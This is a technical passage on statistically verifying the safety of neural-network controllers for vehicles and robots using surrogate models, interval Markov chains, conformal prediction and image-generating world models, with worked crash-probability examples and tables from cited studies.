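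For the H · e bound, testers can measure e on the states that either the network or the surrogate visits, because the two are in the same state until they first disagree. Measuring e on other states does not guarantee the bound. An average over all possible states gives most weight to states that may never occur. In one of Gross's taxi experiments, a network matched the best action in 98.4% of all states and still failed every time. Training data enriched with critical states can instead make a surrogate look worse than it is on ordinary runs.

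A measured e is only an estimate. If a situation occurs in one run in 5,000, 1,000 runs have an 82% chance of missing it. Missing it changes the estimate of the current network's crash probability by at most 0.0002. But retraining may send the network into that situation far more often, and the old value of e would not reflect that.

### Five crashes in 100 visits

A surrogate built from counts can be wrong even if its states are perfect. In the earlier car example, the crash probability of 0.05 in the "close" state comes from five crashes in 100 visits. The Clopper–Pearson method turns this count into an interval from 0.016 to 0.113. The lower end is the crash probability at which five or more crashes in 100 visits would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the probability at which five or fewer would be that rare. If the visits are independent, an interval computed this way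 contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

Call the crash probability in "close" c. If the probability of staying in "close" is fixed at 0.15, the car returns to "cruise" with probability 0.85 − c. Solving the chain's equations gives the crash probability from "cruise":

x = 0.1c / (0.765 + 0.1c)

The requirement x ≤ 0.005 holds only if c is at most about 0.038. The table shows the result for several counts.

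| Crashes | Visits to "close" | 95% interval for c | Resulting range for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.016 to 0.113 | 0.002 to 0.015 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.002 to 0.070 | 0.0003 to 0.009 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 to 0.036 | 0 to 0.0047 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.010 to 0.036 | 0.0013 to 0.0047 |

The engineers can't tell from five crashes whether the car meets the limit, even though the surrogate's point estimate of 0.0065 is above it. Suppose they retrain the network and then record two crashes in 100 new visits. The surrogate's estimate falls to 0.0026, about half the limit, but the true value could still be as high as 0.009. The drop from five crashes to two could also easily be due to chance.

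At a crash rate of 2%, 500 visits to "close" would be enough to establish the limit. The car makes about 0.13 such visits per trip, so 500 visits take nearly 4,000 trips. The real uncertainty is greater, because the probabilities of entering "close" and staying there are also estimates.

### Interval models that cover the true system

Interval Markov models keep this uncertainty by storing a range for each transition probability. The system meets the requirement if the highest crash probability the ranges allow is within the limit, and violates it if the lowest exceeds the limit. Otherwise, the data are insufficient or the states are too coarse to decide.

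This reasoning holds only if every interval contains its true value. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) divide the allowed error among the model's cells. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 cells, each interval is allowed a 0.005% chance of missing its true value. Five crashes in 100 visits would then give an interval from about 0.003 to 0.20. The intervals that Skurka and colleagues learn lack this guarantee.

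Cleaveland and colleagues also account for variation inside a cell. Their surrogate replaces a perception network that detects an obstacle ahead, and each cell covers a range of distances. The counts give the average detection probability in the cell, but detection may be much less likely at the far end. They fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance, measure how much it changes across the cell, and widen the interval by that amount in both directions. Larger cells contain more data, so their intervals start narrower, but they need more widening.

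They prove that, with the chosen confidence, the resulting interval model contains the true probability of avoiding a collision. The proof assumes that the widening is at least as large as the true variation in each cell, and that the model of the car's motion includes everything the car can do. They tested the method on an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. To build the surrogate, they collected 181,000 perception results from 500 runs at constant speed. In 500 separate runs with the braking system, the car crashed in 330.

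When the surrogate used single estimated probabilities, the computed safety ranges never contained the true value, at any cell size. Using intervals without the widening gave ranges that contained it only for small cells, while adding the widening gave ranges that always contained it. This is good evidence for the full method, but the crash rate was 66%, so it does not show that the ranges would be narrow enough to check a limit of 0.5%.

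Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, prove a similar guarantee in two layers. With confidence 1 − α in the recorded data, the real system meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − β. In one simulated task, an agent moves to a target whose position it can only estimate. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.58, and all 1,000 simulated runs in the same conditions succeeded. The guarantee is correct, but it allows a failure rate of up to 42% when the real rate is probably below 0.6%.

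Cell size can affect the computed probability more than the system itself does. In another test, Peper and colleagues halved the width of the cells and raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998, which would satisfy a failure limit of 0.005. However, in their main results for this task, cells of the same size gave guarantees of only 0.69 to 0.84.

Both groups also treat perception errors at successive steps as independent given the state. Real errors often persist. For example, fog that hides an obstacle in one camera frame usually hides it in the next. A system that can survive one missed detection may not survive ten in a row, and a model with independent errors gives such a sequence far too low a probability.

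Peper and colleagues also test whether an old surrogate still fits a new environment. They collect new data, compute for each cell the probability that the new perception probabilities lie inside the old intervals, and report the median over the cells. The median was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments and zero in ten strongly shifted ones, so the test can detect a large change. They left out environments with smaller shifts because they could not tell whether the old surrogate should still apply there. Half the cells may have values below the median, and the system may crash in one of them, so a median of 0.78 does not mean 78% confidence that the safety guarantee still holds.

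### New traces after retraining

Retraining the network changes the system that produced the counts, so each round needs new traces and a new surrogate. If the retrained network brakes earlier, the car may enter "close" at different speeds, and even the effect of braking in that state can change.

A surrogate that models only the camera and the perception network can remain valid after a separate controller is retrained. The probability of detecting an obstacle at exactly 30 metres does not depend on how the car got there, but the average over a cell from 20 to 40 metres changes if the car spends more time at the far end under the new controller. An interval for the old average may therefore no longer be valid, but one that covers the probability at every point in the cell, as Cleaveland and colleagues intend theirs to, still is.

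Repeating the check also raises the chance that at least one interval is too low. Suppose each round uses new data and a 95% interval whose upper end falls below the true probability in at most 2.5% of rounds. Over ten rounds, the chance of this happening at least once can reach 22%. A loop that stops as soon as a controller passes is likely to stop on one of these errors. One remedy is to reserve a final set of runs that isn't used for training or for deciding when to stop.

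*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) avoids rebuilding a surrogate by checking the network itself on simulated runs during training. The method gradually enlarges the region of operating conditions in which the controller passes these checks. This gives a statistical guarantee about the network, but only within the simulator.

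### World models that replace a camera

For a controller that acts on images, the surrogate may have to generate what the camera would see. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train a small network that generates an image from the vehicle's state and a few physical conditions. In their main experiment, a car must brake for an obstacle, and the only physical condition is the height of the sun. They then check whether the car stops in time for every image the network can generate. Their procedure requires every run to be safe and, unlike a probabilistic model checker, does not compute the probability of a crash.

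They measure fidelity by comparing the drawn images with new images from a simulator. SSIM measures how similar two images are in visual structure, and identical images score 1. Lower pixel error is better. The older surrogates are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that another network cannot tell from real ones.

| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | SSIM |
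|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Aircraft taxiing | largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

Image similarity is even less directly related to the crash probability than agreement on actions is. An image can be almost right everywhere and still show the obstacle slightly too small, so that the car brakes late. Akinwande and colleagues also plot the distances that the perception network estimates from the images, but they score the surrogates only on the images.

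To verify the braking system, they divide its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Surrogate | Proved safe | Unsafe run found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The procedure resolved all of the greyscale cells, a large advance on an earlier method that left 38% of them unresolved. But this result is for the GAN with the lowest SSIM in the fidelity table. For the more faithful colour world model, the procedure resolved 82% of the cells and proved only 47% safe. Nearly all of the unresolved cells were ones it had not yet analysed.

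Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system and that nothing formally connects the surrogate to the camera it replaces. The failures were also found using the surrogate, so some could be spurious. Running them in the driving simulator, with the simulator's own images, would show which are real.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) measures a surrogate's error in the controller's actions and the system's trajectories, as well as in the images. On four benchmarks, its surrogate had lower error than a GAN by a factor of 3.2 to 16.6 for images and 1.6 to 16.9 for actions, and its trajectories were 1.2 to 50 times closer to the real ones. The improvement in image quality can therefore be a poor predictor of the improvement in trajectories. The paper's certificates also hold only for the surrogate, and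 it leaves a statistical bound on the difference between surrogate and real trajectories for future work.

### Statistical guarantees for the original system

In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) had already used such a bound on a distilled controller. They train small networks, which take the exact state as input, to imitate a controller that takes images. A verification tool computes every state that the system can reach under the small networks. The researchers then enlarge this region to allow for the difference between the small networks and the original controller.

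They estimate the difference between the two controllers' trajectories with conformal prediction, which assumes only that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. For each small region of starting states, they run both controllers from 60 random starts and record the largest distance between the trajectories in each run. They sort the 60 distances and take the 58th. For a new random start in the same region, the largest distance is at most this value with probability at least 95%. They also try the same procedure on the difference in actions and feed the result into the verification at every step.

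The table shows the share of truly safe regions that each method certified. "No surrogate" means applying conformal prediction to the original controller's runs.

| Task | No surrogate | Difference in trajectories | Difference in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

Measuring the distance between whole trajectories works better than measuring differences in action, because those differences accumulate in the verification even where they would have little effect on the real motion. The surrogate also certifies more than conformal prediction alone. But up to 5% of new runs may exceed the bound, and the crash limit in the car example is only 0.5%. Lowering the 5% to 0.5% would take at least 199 runs per region, and with exactly 199 the bound would be the largest distance seen.

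*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies similar bounds to a learned model of an environment's motion. One option is to bound the model's error separately at each step and add up the chances that a bound fails. If each bound has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails over fifty steps is at most 5%, by the same H · e calculation. The paper's more efficient alternative is to bound the error over the whole run. The final safety bound also accounts for uncertainty about the starting state and for the limited number of samples.

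A direct correction of the final figure may be simpler. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a robot controller many times in simulation and a few times in reality. Each real trial has a simulated copy with the same objects and starting positions. Their basic estimate is

real success rate ≈ average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

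If the controller succeeds in 90% of a large set of simulations, but its success rate in the paired trials is 8 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, the estimate is 82%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid even with a limited number of trials, however inaccurate the simulator is. In the experiments, it needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials to produce a similar interval.

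The same correction could apply to a surrogate's predictions, but the saving in real trips depends on how well the surrogate predicts which trips will end in a crash. A surrogate may correctly give every trip a crash probability of 0.004 without indicating which four trips in 1,000 will crash. The results of the paired trials would then vary as much as ordinary crash counts, and the user would need about as many real trips as without the surrogate.
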